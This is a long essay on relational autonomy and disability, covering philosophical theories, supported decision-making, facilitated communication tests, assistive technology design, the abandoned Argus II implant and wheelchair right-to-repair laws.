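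Philosophers usually discuss Oshana's theory alongside substantive theories, which build particular values into autonomy. Hers is unusual among them because its requirements concern people's circumstances and do not limit what they can want. Oshana accepts that her account is "perfectionist" in the sense that it favours some ways of living whatever the person herself thinks of them.

Critics find Oshana's view disrespectful because it seems to contradict a competent woman who says that she accepts her restricted life. Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that some theories make idealised social conditions part of autonomy, and that applying them in the world as it is leads to recommendations that reinforce oppression. An official who concludes that a disabled resident's circumstances have left her without autonomy may feel freer to overrule her, even though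 the official's power was the original problem. Humphries (2025) defends Oshana against this kind of charge in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

Part of the answer is that being autonomous in one's life as a whole differs from being autonomous in a single matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous people in general but unable to control their smoking. Oshana's theory is about the whole life, so someone can lack autonomy in her sense and still make a particular decision well. The official would need some further reason to overrule that decision.

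In Andrea Westlund's dialogical theory, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable, when other people challenge her, for the commitments that guide what she does. She may answer with a story instead of an argument, the critic may be imaginary, and she doesn't have to convince anyone. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, insists that besides being able to answer, the person has to feel that she owes an answer and be open to finding that she has none. Someone who defers too deeply hears every challenge "as addressed through her to someone else", such as her husband.

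Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, objects that people can answer for themselves only if they already think themselves competent and worthy to do so. In one of Benson's earlier examples, a physician treats his excitable, passionate wife as hysterical. She trusts him and the science he appeals to, so she stops trusting herself, though she reasons as well as ever. Many disabled people have had years of assessments by professionals who similarly discounted their judgment. Westlund agrees that severe self-doubt could undermine autonomy but doubts that her theory has to specify which attitudes to oneself autonomy requires.

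In the same symposium as Benson, Christman asks why the other party has to be a person. He points out that if answering challenges matters only because it improves a person's reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. That was a thought experiment in 2011, but the man with ADHD could now ask his chatbot to question his plans every Sunday.

Diana Meyers makes a related point in Veltman and Piper. Because Westlund allows the conversation to take place inside someone's head, a fanatic can hold it there and remain as fixed in his views as before. Meyers still finds the theory useful for doctors and social workers who must decide quickly whether to override someone. They can't establish how a patient would feel about the history of her desires, but they can ask for her reasons. Meyers would treat good answers as sufficient for leaving the patient alone, but she doubts that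 they should be required. Her doubt matters here because Morris's young man, who said yes by looking straight at a person, could express a preference but could hardly have defended it to a critic.

### The man with ADHD

In the ordinary version of his case, the man started using the chatbot because his bills were going unpaid. He skims the timetable, moves a few things and ignores others. He could take his list to a rival product, and he could explain to his sister why he does paperwork before noon. He passes all three tests, which don't depend on whether he could have written the timetable himself.

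Suppose instead that the chatbot treats unpaid hobbies as optional and has been pushing his choir practice to the bottom of the list for months. He hasn't noticed this, but he has stopped going and now believes he never cared much for singing. By Christman's test, his indifference isn't authentically his if he would be dismayed to find out what happened and want the old attachment back. He might still pass Westlund's test, since he may have a good answer when asked why he stopped, such as being tired on Thursdays. Westlund says that a person "domesticates" the obscure outside processes that shaped her commitments by holding herself answerable for them. Oshana would probably say that a man can lose one hobby and still have authority over his life.

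In another version, nothing has nudged him and he likes the arrangement. But his employer requires this tool and sets his hours by it, and the company behind it can change how it ranks his tasks without asking him. He can explain why he goes along with this and wouldn't repudiate it on reflection, so he passes both Christman's test and Westlund's. Oshana would still conclude, however contented he was, that other people control the routine affairs of his working day to a considerable extent. She says something similar about medieval serfs, whose lords controlled far more.

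Or he may be free to leave, and know exactly how he came to rely on the tool. His sister asks why he no longer visits their mother on Sundays, and he says that it isn't on the timetable. She asks whether he thinks it should be, and he tells her to ask the chatbot. He fails Westlund's test, because he treats a question about his own commitments as one for the chatbot to answer. He may well pass Christman's. It is less clear whether he passes Oshana's, since he could still overrule the timetable but doesn't.

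One could easily apply Westlund's test to him unfairly. A person with ADHD may refuse to reopen the plan at nine in the morning because doing so would disrupt the whole day. "Ask me tonight" is a reasonable answer, and Westlund does not think autonomous people owe reasons to everyone on demand.

Mackenzie has suggested that the rival theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. Oshana's concerns the opportunities a person has, procedural theories concern the skills she uses in deciding, and Westlund's concerns the authority she claims over her own decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open whether someone needs all of these to be autonomous. Still, Mackenzie's suggestion fits the man's case better than choosing one theory would, because his problems need different remedies. He needs to know how the tool ranks his tasks, and he needs an employer who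 lets him change tools and a sister who keeps asking.

### Choosing from a short menu

A person can reason well about options that other people have made needlessly poor. The bioethicist Anita Ho centres her criticism of medical ethics on this problem. Hospitals usually judge one patient and one decision at a time, asking whether the patient is competent, understands the options and is free from coercion. Ho (2008) argues in *The Individualist Model of Autonomy and the Challenge of Disability* that hospitals asking these questions overlook how institutions and prejudice determine which options the patient has.

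Ho's most serious examples are three disabled Americans who went to court for the right to die. Larry McAfee became quadriplegic in a motorcycle accident and wanted to turn off his respirator. Medicaid would not pay for attendants at home, so he had to live in a hospital or a nursing home. Once he could get care at home and use his skills as an engineer, he no longer wanted to die. Elizabeth Bouvia, a 26-year-old graduate student with cerebral palsy, asked the court to stop a hospital from feeding her artificially. The court concentrated on her physical condition and paid little attention to her recent miscarriage, her failing marriage or the people who had told her she would never be employable. She also changed her mind about wanting to die.

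Kenneth Bergstedt became quadriplegic at ten and lived for another 21 years in his father's care, writing poetry. When his father became terminally ill, Bergstedt feared ending up in a nursing home. A Nevada court acknowledged that he might have wanted to live if he had found another caregiver. But it considered only his right to have his respirator disconnected, and he died.

The cases show that a person can pass the usual tests of competence and consent while making a choice that depends on something a public budget could change. Three well-publicised cases can't show how often this happens, and Ho accepts that some people would prefer death whatever support they had. Bergstedt would be a difficult case for Christman's theory, because he understood very well why he wanted to die. Oshana's theory handles his case more easily, because it counts a lack of options as itself a loss of autonomy.

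Ho finds a subtler pressure in prenatal testing. By the time she wrote, professional bodies in the United States and Canada and a screening committee in Britain recommended offering every pregnant woman a screening test for Down's syndrome. No one is forced to accept, but Ho argues that when a test is routine, accepting it looks like what a responsible mother does, and that doctors may say little about how people with the condition live. She cites a review of international data from 1980 to 1998 in which 92–93% of women ended the pregnancy after a diagnosis, though she grants that we can't tell their reasons from this figure. An employer could similarly pressure the man with ADHD without coercing him, for example by cutting the job of the colleague who used to help him plan, on the grounds that everyone has a chatbot now.

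Ho argues that an unjust society shapes disabled people's choices, but she firmly opposes protecting them from choosing badly. She says that denying assisted death only to people with impairments would treat them as "less than persons". She would accept their own interpretation of their situation and offer them more information and better alternatives. On this view, the state has a duty to improve poor options, but their being poor doesn't justify taking the choice away.

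### A helper who does some of the thinking

McAfee, Bouvia and Bergstedt could all say what they wanted. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, two American philosophers, consider people who can't put together an idea of a good life by themselves. In *Thinking About the Good* (2009) and related work, they argue that another person's thinking can serve as a prosthesis. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

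1. Liberal philosophers respect a person's idea of the good because it is hers, even if they think it is mistaken.
2. They allow for great variety in these ideas, but they tend to assume that each person forms one by thinking independently.
3. People differ in how well they can do that, just as they differ in how well they can walk.
4. An artificial leg does part of the work of walking, and the walk still belongs to the person who wears it.
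5. So a trusted helper can do part of the work of thinking, and the resulting idea of the good can still belong to the person it is about.

Suppose a woman doesn't speak. Her brother notices that she is calm beside water, is frightened in crowded rooms, and laughs more with one cousin. He concludes that she would like to live somewhere quiet near the river, close to the cousin, a plan she could not have formed herself. He tries it for a weekend and changes it based on how she responds. Silvers and Francis would say that he has done some of her thinking without replacing her idea of the good with his own, since everything in the plan came from her responses.

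This explains how a carer's close attention could increase a person's self-direction as well as their comfort, which Kittay and Morris left unexplained. It also avoids treating people's ideas as less their own because somebody helped form them. Most people work out what they want partly by talking to friends.

The obvious objection to comparing the brother to an artificial leg is that he has preferences and beliefs of his own. He may love rivers, be tired of driving across town, or believe that quiet places are good for disabled people. He decides which of his sister's reactions count as evidence, and he could read the same laugh as delight or as nerves. She can't correct him in words, so much of the preference he attributes to her may come from him, even if he sincerely believes it is hers.

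Silvers and Francis can reply that this would misuse the method, and that the helper has to keep returning to the person's own responses. That is the right standard, but the brother can't tell for himself whether he is meeting it, because he would feel equally confident either way. The comparison with a prosthesis therefore shows that a helper's thinking can serve someone else's idea of the good, but other people have to find out whether a particular helper's thinking does.

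### Supported decision-making

Lawyers and disability organisations have put a similar idea into practice through supported decision-making, in which a person keeps the legal right to decide and chooses people to help her do it. Under guardianship, by contrast, a court finds that she can't manage her affairs and appoints someone else to decide for her.

Texas passed the first American statute on supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and its procedure is fairly typical. An adult with a disability picks a supporter, perhaps a sister or a friend, and they fill in a form that lists which parts of life the support covers, such as health, housing or money. The supporter may collect information, explain the options and their consequences, and tell other people what the person has decided. The form states that the supporter may not make the decision. Both sign it in front of two witnesses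 or a notary, and it is valid only if they sign without coercion or undue influence. If the person later needs an operation, she can take her sister to the appointment. The sister puts the surgeon's explanation into simpler words, and they talk it over. The person then consents or refuses, and the surgeon must treat the decision as hers.

The idea owes much of its international standing to Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Under the article, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Safeguards must ensure that this support respects the person's rights, will and preferences, is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fits the person's circumstances, lasts for the shortest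 time possible, and is regularly reviewed by an independent and impartial authority.

The UN committee that oversees the convention went further in its *General comment No. 1* (2014), calling on states to abolish systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the committee says, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of on what they judge to be in her best interests. She must be able to refuse, change or end support at any time. Outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who seems not to be following her wishes. The committee finds undue influence where a supporter's dealings with her show signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation.

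Not everyone agrees that guardianship should be abolished. When Canada ratified the convention, it reserved the right to keep using substitute decision-makers in appropriate circumstances. Mackenzie, writing in Veltman and Piper, thinks that some patients need "extensive social scaffolding" from carers to decide autonomously, and that in other cases a legal guardian or relatives should decide. The two sides may differ little when someone has given almost no sign of what she wants, because a best interpretation of her will then involves about as much discretion as a judgement about her interests. They differ more over the many people under guardianship who can say what they want but whose guardians may lawfully ignore it.

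There is little evidence on how well supported decision-making works. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, in *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?* (2013), found very little research on how such arrangements work in practice or whether they lead to better decisions. They warned that a supporter could steer someone in private with less oversight than a guardian has. Small pilots since about 2010, including ones in South Australia and Massachusetts, have reported encouraging results, with participants saying they felt more confident and more in control. But these participants had willing and carefully chosen supporters, and people whose relatives want their money are unlikely to volunteer for such a project. The pilots therefore suggest that supported decision-making can work with good supporters, but they provide little evidence on how well the safeguards catch bad ones.

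### Facilitated communication

The hardest case for all these ideas is facilitated communication, which spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. A helper, called a facilitator, steadies the hand or arm of a person who speaks little or not at all while that person picks out letters on a keyboard. The helpers were neither greedy nor threatening, and parents who had never had a conversation with their child began to receive fluent sentences. It seemed to be a success for the approach Kittay and Morris recommend, in which an attentive helper assumes that the other person has something to say.

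Researchers tested facilitated communication by controlling what the facilitator knew. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi describe the usual design in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*. A screen prevents the facilitator from seeing an object that the researchers show to the disabled person. If the disabled person is writing the messages, she should still be able to name the object. In a more revealing version, published in 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz used a T-shaped screen to show the two people different pictures at the same time. If the disabled person sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, the typed word shows which of them chose it. The typed answers matched the facilitator's picture, and they were correct only when both people had seen the same picture.

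Later reviews confirmed the result. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the research for a committee that an international society for alternative forms of communication had set up to determine who wrote the messages. It found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control", according to *Systematic Reviews*, a page on a website run by critics of the method. *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) searched the more recent literature and found no study showing that disabled people had written the messages.

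The facilitators were sincere. Saloviita and colleagues report that they seem unaware of their part in producing the messages and are surprised when someone shows them the evidence. They probably move the other person's hand without knowing it, as people at a séance move the pointer. The harm was still serious. *Critiques of Facilitated Communication*, a bibliography on the same critics' website, includes a response to the story of someone who spent a year in jail after a false accusation of abuse. Disabled people also lost years in which someone might have found a way for them to communicate for themselves.

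Defenders of the method reply that it is demeaning to make disabled people prove that their words are their own, and that critics assume a person who can't speak can't think. The complaint about unequal treatment has some force, since nobody else has to name a picture before others will listen. But the critics answer, in their list of *misleading articles*, that everyone knows of intelligent people who don't speak, such as Stephen Hawking, and that the method itself takes away people's agency. They are right about agency, because if the facilitator is writing the messages, refusing to test them lets the facilitator keep speaking in the disabled person's place. A failed test shows only that these messages don't express the person's thoughts; it isn't evidence that she has none.

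None of the three theories of autonomy would have revealed that the facilitator was writing the messages if people had applied them through the keyboard. If someone had asked whether the person approved of the arrangement on reflection, the facilitator would have unwittingly typed yes. The messages might have passed Westlund's test most easily, since they could have defended the person's commitments fluently. Looking for the UN committee's signs of undue influence would not have revealed the problem either, because there was no fear, threat or intended deception. All these tests depend on the answers coming from the person, and someone has to check that in a way the helper doesn't control.

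A check on authorship has to distinguish the disabled person's writing from the facilitator's. Critics fault a 2012 Italian study for treating disagreements between the two as evidence that the disabled person was the author, because a facilitator who doesn't know that she is writing can also produce disagreement. In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds up a letter board instead of the person's hand. Practitioners of these methods have resisted controlled tests, so the case against the methods rests more on practitioners' anecdotes and on the methods' resemblance to facilitated communication. A simple test in which the person identifies a picture hidden from the helper would provide better evidence.

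Such a test does not require self-sufficiency. Someone who types with her eyes on a speech device may depend on it completely and would still pass easily, because she can report things that nobody around her knows. The test does not always need language, either. The brother who thinks his sister loves the river could write down how he expects her to react there and in two other places, then ask someone who hasn't read his predictions to watch her. In supported decision-making, a doctor can ask the supporter to wait outside for ten minutes. The man with ADHD can compare the timetable with what he typed that morning, but he would have to look back over several months to find out what has happened to his choir practice.

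## What assistive technology is for and who controls it

Disabled people who use assistive technology, such as wheelchairs, hearing aids and reading apps, get help from the people who make it. Someone who speaks by typing with her eyes will never meet these people. An engineer decided how long she has to look at a letter before the device accepts it, and the manufacturer decides what a repair costs. She can't dismiss either of them the way a doctor can send a supporter out of the room.

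The US Technology-Related Assistance Act of 1988, which funded state programmes to get devices to disabled people, defined assistive technology by its use to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities". Climbing stairs and reading a bill are functional capabilities, and the definition doesn't require a person to do them alone. But according to *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026), engineers and researchers of the period saw the goal as doing tasks without relying on other people. They measured how many tasks users completed, how many errors they made and how soon they could manage unaided.

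These are sensible things to measure when a blind woman wants to read her bank statements in private, but less so when she is choosing a birthday card and would like a friend's opinion, because any help from the friend then counts against the device.

### Interdependence as a frame for design

Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, offered accessibility researchers another way to look at devices. They drew on disability studies and on activists such as Mia Mingus, who had already rejected the ideal of doing everything alone. Their frame has four commitments:

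1. Study the relations among people, technologies and surroundings, instead of one user with one device.
2. Notice that several kinds of help can go on at the same time.
3. Give disabled people credit for the work they do to make things accessible, which others tend to overlook.
4. Challenge hierarchies that rank people by ability.

One of their cases is a visually impaired couple, William and Emily, who go shopping with a guide dog. William, Emily and the dog each keep supplying something the others lack, so a researcher who tested whether William could find the right shelf alone would miss most of how they shop. Another is a government office where three colleagues have different disabilities. Abby pushes Crissy's wheelchair while Crissy describes what she can see. Abby also spent six years building good relations with nondisabled colleagues, until a whole team began producing PDFs that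 everyone could read, and testing her software would not have shown that work.

The frame also draws attention to the work blind people do when they use Be My Eyes, an app that connects them with sighted volunteers. The app presents the blind person as the one who requests help, but Bennett, Brady and Branham point out that she also has to aim the camera, explain what she needs to know and make sense of the answer.

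Bennett and colleagues present interdependence as a complement to independence and as one orientation designers could adopt. Their account gives designers no way to decide when a device should help someone act alone and when it should help people act together. Cynthia Bennett, who is blind, later warned in *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design* (2020) that interdependence "is not a utopia", partly because it is hard to stay simply friends with someone you have come to rely on for access. During California's wildfires and power cuts in 2019, disabled activists raised money for generators and air purifiers and gave them to people who needed them to stay alive. Stacey Milbern, one of the main organisers, criticised people who romanticised this effort, because their praise excused the institutions responsible.

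Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) adopted the idea of interdependence quickly but often superficially. In *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI*, Yildiz and Gerling (2026) reviewed 70 papers, selected from 894 records, that did more than mention it in passing. Of these, 37 gave no clear definition of interdependence, and 50 cited only other HCI research for the idea, with nothing from disability studies or activism. Most of the 70 papers used interdependence to interpret their findings, and only six used it to design or evaluate anything.

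The review's more serious complaint is that many papers treat collaboration as good in itself without addressing who sets its terms or whose labour keeps it going. One paper explained interdependence by saying that disabled people's lives are highly interdependent with those of caregivers, family and support staff, which comes close to the old picture of helpers and helped. Gerling and Katta Spiel had earlier given a useful counterexample. A physically disabled person who needs someone else to set up a single-user virtual reality system relies on more people than before, but the reliance isn't mutual, and she would be better off with a headset she could put on herself.

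### Getting help in India

Most studies of interdependence come from rich countries, but Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Help and The Social Construction of Access*, applied the concept to how blind people in India find their way indoors. According to a version of the study in Kameswaran's doctoral dissertation, *Help Facilitates Accessibility* (2024), the researchers interviewed 11 blind people and five relatives who often accompanied them. Six of the 11 also had a friend or relative film them on their usual trips.

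The participants normally got around with help from other people. Step heights often differed between buildings, some lifts had touch screens with no audio, and a cane was hard to use in a crowded bank. One man said that when he bumped into other customers, they asked him, "hey can't you see?" Most participants had taken mobility training, which taught them how to ask for help and work with a helper as well as how to use a cane.

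Two of the filmed trips show how much help can differ in quality. One man goes to a cash machine with a companion who holds his hand and shoulder. The companion doesn't mention the steps, probably because he knows his friend can feel them from the change of pace, but he does tell him about the door. On the other trip, a stranger politely asks a blind man what help he needs, then takes the hand holding his cane, so the man struggles to use the cane. Both men arrive, so an engineer who counted completed tasks would score the trips equally.

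The published paper sorts the help into self-initiated, serendipitous and obligatory kinds. The dissertation contrasts "dutiful" help from family and close friends with "compassionate" help from strangers. Participants generally preferred the dutiful kind, because relatives knew what they needed and let them relax. One said that strangers want to "finish it off fast". But relatives in India also appeal to duty when they make decisions for a disabled person, so accepting the most comfortable help can mean losing a good deal of say. The sample was small and was recruited through charities, so it can't show how often that happens.

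Another of Kameswaran's studies looked at how blind people in Indian cities paid for taxis. Riders found it hard to tell banknotes apart and had to trust the driver to give the right change. Uber's app let them pay through a digital wallet that worked with a screen reader, which reads a display aloud. The app of its Indian rival, Ola, had unlabelled buttons, and neither riders nor drivers could add the labels. One rider who preferred to pay digitally therefore went back to cash, since he could at least ask the driver which note was which.

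### Technoableism and the exoskeleton

A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps to the legs and trunk and lets some people with paralysed legs stand and take steps. News reports tend to show the user rising from a wheelchair while relatives cry. The user generally needs crutches, moves slowly, and may need a trained companion nearby, but can cross town and carry shopping in a wheelchair.

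Ashley Shew, a disabled American philosopher of technology, coined the word technoableism for the attitude behind such reports. It is the belief that technology should fix disabled people, presented as a way of empowering them. Shew objects to the assumption that walking is success and using a wheelchair is defeat, which can lead funders to pay for research on walking while the local library still has no ramp. Her criticism doesn't apply to good reasons for wanting an exoskeleton, such as the health benefits of standing or the pleasure of talking to people at eye level.

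Jang and colleagues read Shew as challenging the idea that technology should "solve" disability at all. That is harder to defend than the narrower complaint that engineers assume what disabled people want without asking them. Some impairments cause pain or get steadily worse, and many people who have them would like a solution. The narrower complaint still applies to many devices.

Aimi Hamraie and Kelly Fritsch go further in their *Crip Technoscience Manifesto* (2019). ("Crip" is an insult that some disabled people have reclaimed.) They treat disabled people as experts and makers who already adapt the world to suit themselves, and they call interdependence a "political technology". On their view, wheelchair users would decide from the start what engineers should work on, and might well ask for a longer-lasting battery before robotic legs.

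Disabled people's contributions to a design are easily forgotten, even when the product succeeds. The kitchenware company OXO says that its founder, Sam Farber, created its thick-handled vegetable peeler for his wife, Betsey, who struggled with a metal one. Bennett had taught this story as a model of good design. Betsey Farber, a former architect, later told the disabled activist Liz Jackson that people would probably remember her "as having arthritis rather than having the conceptual idea".

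Not every disabled person wants to be credited as a designer, though. Bennett held workshops where disabled people made models of things they had adapted or invented. Carrie, who uses a wheelchair, had found a way to cook at a lower surface by using a stool. She asked whether she should have to go on making stools for herself forever, and said of being a designer, "That feels like a job title I don't want." Her remark is a fair warning to admirers of crip technoscience that someone can want a say in how kitchens are built without wanting to do the work themselves.

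### Relational sovereignty

Jang and colleagues looked for what this research has in common. They searched the main HCI conferences and journals from January 2011 to June 2025 for work on the social side of accessibility, such as stigma, communication and identity. The search returned 8,731 results, which they narrowed to 605 relevant papers. The first author then picked the 90 that were most informative about independence and interdependence, and drew 362 concepts from them. The team interpreted these concepts using theories of psychological needs, of social interaction, and of how technology and power shape bodies.

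They found that papers frequently equated autonomy with independence. When researchers wrote that a device supported autonomy, they often meant that people used it without assistance, whether or not people wanted to. One study concerned a smartwatch meant to help children manage their daily goals. The children liked the reminders. But the system gave the parent a phone and the child a watch, with a rigid split between them, and it was designed as if every child should move from managing goals with a parent to managing them alone. Some children preferred to keep doing it together. The watch also helped families by giving them something to blame for unpopular screen-time rules, a benefit that had little to do with self-reliance.

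Help from others also had benefits and drawbacks. Video calls connected people who stutter around the world, but the software favoured whoever spoke fastest. Jang and colleagues concluded that people cared less about whether they acted alone or with others than about who had the power to decide. They call this power "relational sovereignty", the recognised authority to choose when to act independently or with others, and on what terms. It includes a say over what counts as success, so a person with a chronic illness could count a day's rest as an achievement. Jang and colleagues borrow the word "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements for self-government.

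Their matrix separates how a person acts from who has authority over the arrangement:

| | Conditional: others dictate the terms | Recognised: others uphold the person's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | People who don't use voice chat in social virtual reality have to cope by themselves on platforms that favour speech | People with chronic illnesses can withdraw to a quiet space and rest without losing support later |
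| **Interdependence** | Families and clinicians seeking devices for disabled children wait months for insurers, who may refuse anything they don't judge "evidence-based" | People who stutter get meeting software with an "I'm not done" signal and a pause before fluent speakers can cut back in |

In older thinking, the goal was to move people up the table, from interdependence to independence. Jang and colleagues want designers to move people from left to right. They also redefine dependence as the whole left-hand column, so that it means a lack of power over the terms. A woman who would be stuck without her attendants depends on them in the ordinary sense, however well they follow her instructions, but not in the new sense. The new definition spares her an insulting label, but it also makes it harder to say that she has something to lose if the attendants leave.

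The evidence for the left-hand column is stronger than the evidence for the right. The virtual reality and insurance cases describe what people went through. The stutterers' example comes from features they designed with researchers, and the rest example comes from a study that used speculative designs. Neither shows a group upholding someone's terms over months or years. The 90 papers also can't reliably show how common any pattern is, because the first author chose them because they dealt with this tension, and the team doesn't report how many confused autonomy with independence.

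### Is it enough to ask who sets the terms?

Jang and colleagues intend their idea as a single test of whether other people recognise and uphold the disabled user's aims and terms. It distinguishes the two trips in India well. The stranger may have helped as much as the companion did, but he took control of the cane.

However, an arrangement has terms about price, timing, privacy and repairs, and different people may set each of them. An American who hires her own attendant decides who comes and when. But under a system called electronic visit verification, the attendant may have to clock in and out on a government-issued phone, and disabled activists fear that the phone could record what goes on in the home. Her arrangement belongs in the right-hand column for the choice of attendant and in the left-hand column for privacy. Filling in the matrix separately for each term would be more useful,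 but it would mean giving up on a single criterion.

Other people have claims too. Someone who stutters wants the meeting to slow down, and a colleague with chronic fatigue wants it to end by eleven. Both are disabled, and they can't both decide how the meeting runs. Jang and colleagues sensibly say that groups should define their norms together, but then the standard is a fair way of settling disagreements rather than one user's authority. Kittay's worry about attendants also applies, because a worker whose employer sets all the terms has no say in them.

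Users' control over a technology doesn't guarantee a good result. *Depending on Independence*, a study of one disabled researcher's own daily use of technology, describes how a device for getting from wheelchair to bed gradually eroded a physical skill that had been hard to acquire. A person could choose such a device freely, use it as she liked and still regret losing the skill. Conversely, most wheelchair users have no part in writing brake standards and are probably glad that experts do it.

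Asking who sets the terms is a good way to start assessing any device, because it draws attention to power that a count of completed tasks leaves out. But the question can't settle everything Jang and colleagues use it to settle. It also reveals too little about what happens when the other side stops doing its part, as when a company sincerely promises to respect its users' wishes and then runs out of money.

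### The end of support for the Argus II

The Argus II was a retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small computer the user wore. The computer turned the video into signals and sent them to the implant, which had 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches and flashes of light, which they learned to interpret as a doorway, a kerb or a person. Second Sight, the Californian company that made the implant, won approval to sell it in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013, for about $150,000.

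Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an investigation for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, that Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant. In March 2020 the company laid off most of its staff and came close to shutting down. More than 350 people worldwide had its implants. One recipient, Ross Doerr, had been looking forward to a software upgrade. He heard rumours and rang his rehabilitation therapist, who told him that the staff had just lost their jobs and that he would not get the upgrade.

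Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, broke his processing unit later that year. No other company made one that would work with his implant, and he got his sight back only because he tracked down spare equipment through his own contacts. Doerr needed a scan to check for a brain tumour, and had trouble finding out from the company whether an MRI was safe with its implant.

The MRI problem is the more instructive of the two because it shows that people can stop relying on a device and still depend on the company that made it. Perk depended on Second Sight because he used the device. But a patient who had stopped using the Argus II years earlier might still have the electrodes in his eye, and he would need the company's technical information before an MRI scan. Barbara Campbell's implant stopped working in 2013, and she left it in because surgery to remove it carried risks.

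This could happen without anyone wishing the patients harm. Second Sight had developed a difficult product for a tiny market and couldn't make it profitable. A rule requiring such firms to guarantee support for life might stop some of them from starting, and blind people who would gladly take the risk would lose the chance. One much cheaper safeguard would be for a company to give its safety data and technical designs to a third party before the first operation, with instructions to release them if support ended. This wouldn't have paid for Perk's new processing unit, but it would have given Doerr's doctors the information they needed.

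The press called the Argus II a bionic eye, the kind of language Shew objects to. The phrase describes the implant as a finished repair to a person's body, but users had entered a long relationship with a supplier. They needed to know about the supplier's finances as well as the implant's clinical results.

### Who may repair a wheelchair

Wheelchairs often break down. For *Increases in Wheelchair Breakdowns, Repairs, and Adverse Consequences for People with Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* (2012), Lynn Worobey and colleagues surveyed 723 Americans with spinal cord injuries who used a wheelchair at least 40 hours a week. More than half had needed a repair in the previous six months. Some breakdowns left people stranded, injured or unable to get to work or a medical appointment. People who got their chairs through the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid had these problems more often than people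 who got them through the Department of Veterans Affairs, workers' compensation or vocational rehabilitation.

The owner of a complex power chair often can't have it fixed at the nearest workshop, because manufacturers have restricted parts, manuals and diagnostic software to their authorised dealers. Even changing the joystick settings can require the dealer's software. A specialist fits the chair to one person's body, so a borrowed one may cause pressure sores. A user may therefore spend weeks in bed waiting for a technician, even if they know exactly which part has failed.

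By the 1988 definition, the chair greatly improves its owner's functional capabilities, at least while it works. In terms of the matrix, she goes where she likes without anyone's help, but the manufacturer and dealer control the conditions under which she does so.

Colorado passed the first American right-to-repair law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. It requires manufacturers to supply owners and independent repairers with the parts, tools, software and documentation needed to fix a chair. California and Washington later passed similar laws. Manufacturers object that a badly adjusted chair can throw its user into the road. Some repairs do carry that risk, but manufacturers can address it with training and clear manuals, and it is also dangerous for users to be left without a chair.

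In *Despite a First-Ever 'Right-to-Repair' Law…* (2022), an article for Kaiser Health News, Markian Hawryluk explained why the law would not be enough. Two large national companies dominated the supply of complex wheelchairs. Insurers paid poorly for repairs, so suppliers had little reason to employ more technicians. An owner can now legally buy a motor but still has to find someone to fit it and someone to pay for it. Colorado addressed part of this with a separate law that stopped its Medicaid programme from requiring prior approval for repairs to complex wheelchairs.

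In 2024, Connecticut instead gave dealers a deadline, generally ten business days, to complete a wheelchair repair. Colorado's law helps owners who have somewhere else to take the chair, but Connecticut's is more useful to someone in a small town with one dealer, provided that an official is willing to enforce the deadline.

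## When reliance becomes capture by the provider

The repair laws in Colorado and Connecticut weaken a dealer's power over a wheelchair owner without reducing her need for the chair. Political theorists and sociologists have tried to describe this kind of power in general terms, and we can use their accounts to build a test for capture.

The political theorist Robert Goodin came to the problem through the welfare state. In *Reasons for Welfare* (1988), Goodin defended public benefits as protection for people whose dependence others could exploit. On his account, a relationship leaves someone open to exploitation under four conditions:

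1. One party has more power than the other.
2. The weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies in order to protect vital interests.
3. The weaker party can't get it from anyone else.
4. The stronger party has discretion over whether to supply it.

Exploitation requires all four conditions, so removing any one prevents it. Colorado's legislators targeted the third and Connecticut's the fourth. A pension paid as a legal right also removes the fourth, which addresses Edward Sparer's complaint about caseworkers, though the pensioner still depends on the cheque.

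Goodin's third condition is hard to apply because few people have nowhere else to go. The blind woman has other apps, but they garble her bank's layout. Whether she can get the service elsewhere is a matter of degree, and an older sociological theory accounts for that better.

### How much a provider can take

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom. He argued that B depends more on A the more B cares about goals that A controls, and less the more easily B can reach those goals another way, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that this power equals B's dependence on A, or P(ab) = D(ba).

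He left the exact formula to empirical research, but a simple version shows how the rule works. Suppose a reading app is worth 100 a month to a blind user, after she has paid for it. Her next best option, a poorer app plus a neighbour's help, is worth 30, and the time and trouble of switching come to 10 a month. She would have 20 if she left, so the company can worsen her terms by 80 before she would be better off leaving. A second user values the app equally but sees well enough to manage with a magnifier, which is worth 90 to him. Switching would be the same trouble for him, so he would have 80 if he left, and the company can worsen his terms by only 20.

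If a law made switching free, her figure would drop from 80 to 70 and his from 20 to 10. The law would halve the company's power over the man, who already had a good alternative, but would reduce its power over the woman, who didn't, by only an eighth. She would gain far more from a second decent app than from free switching.

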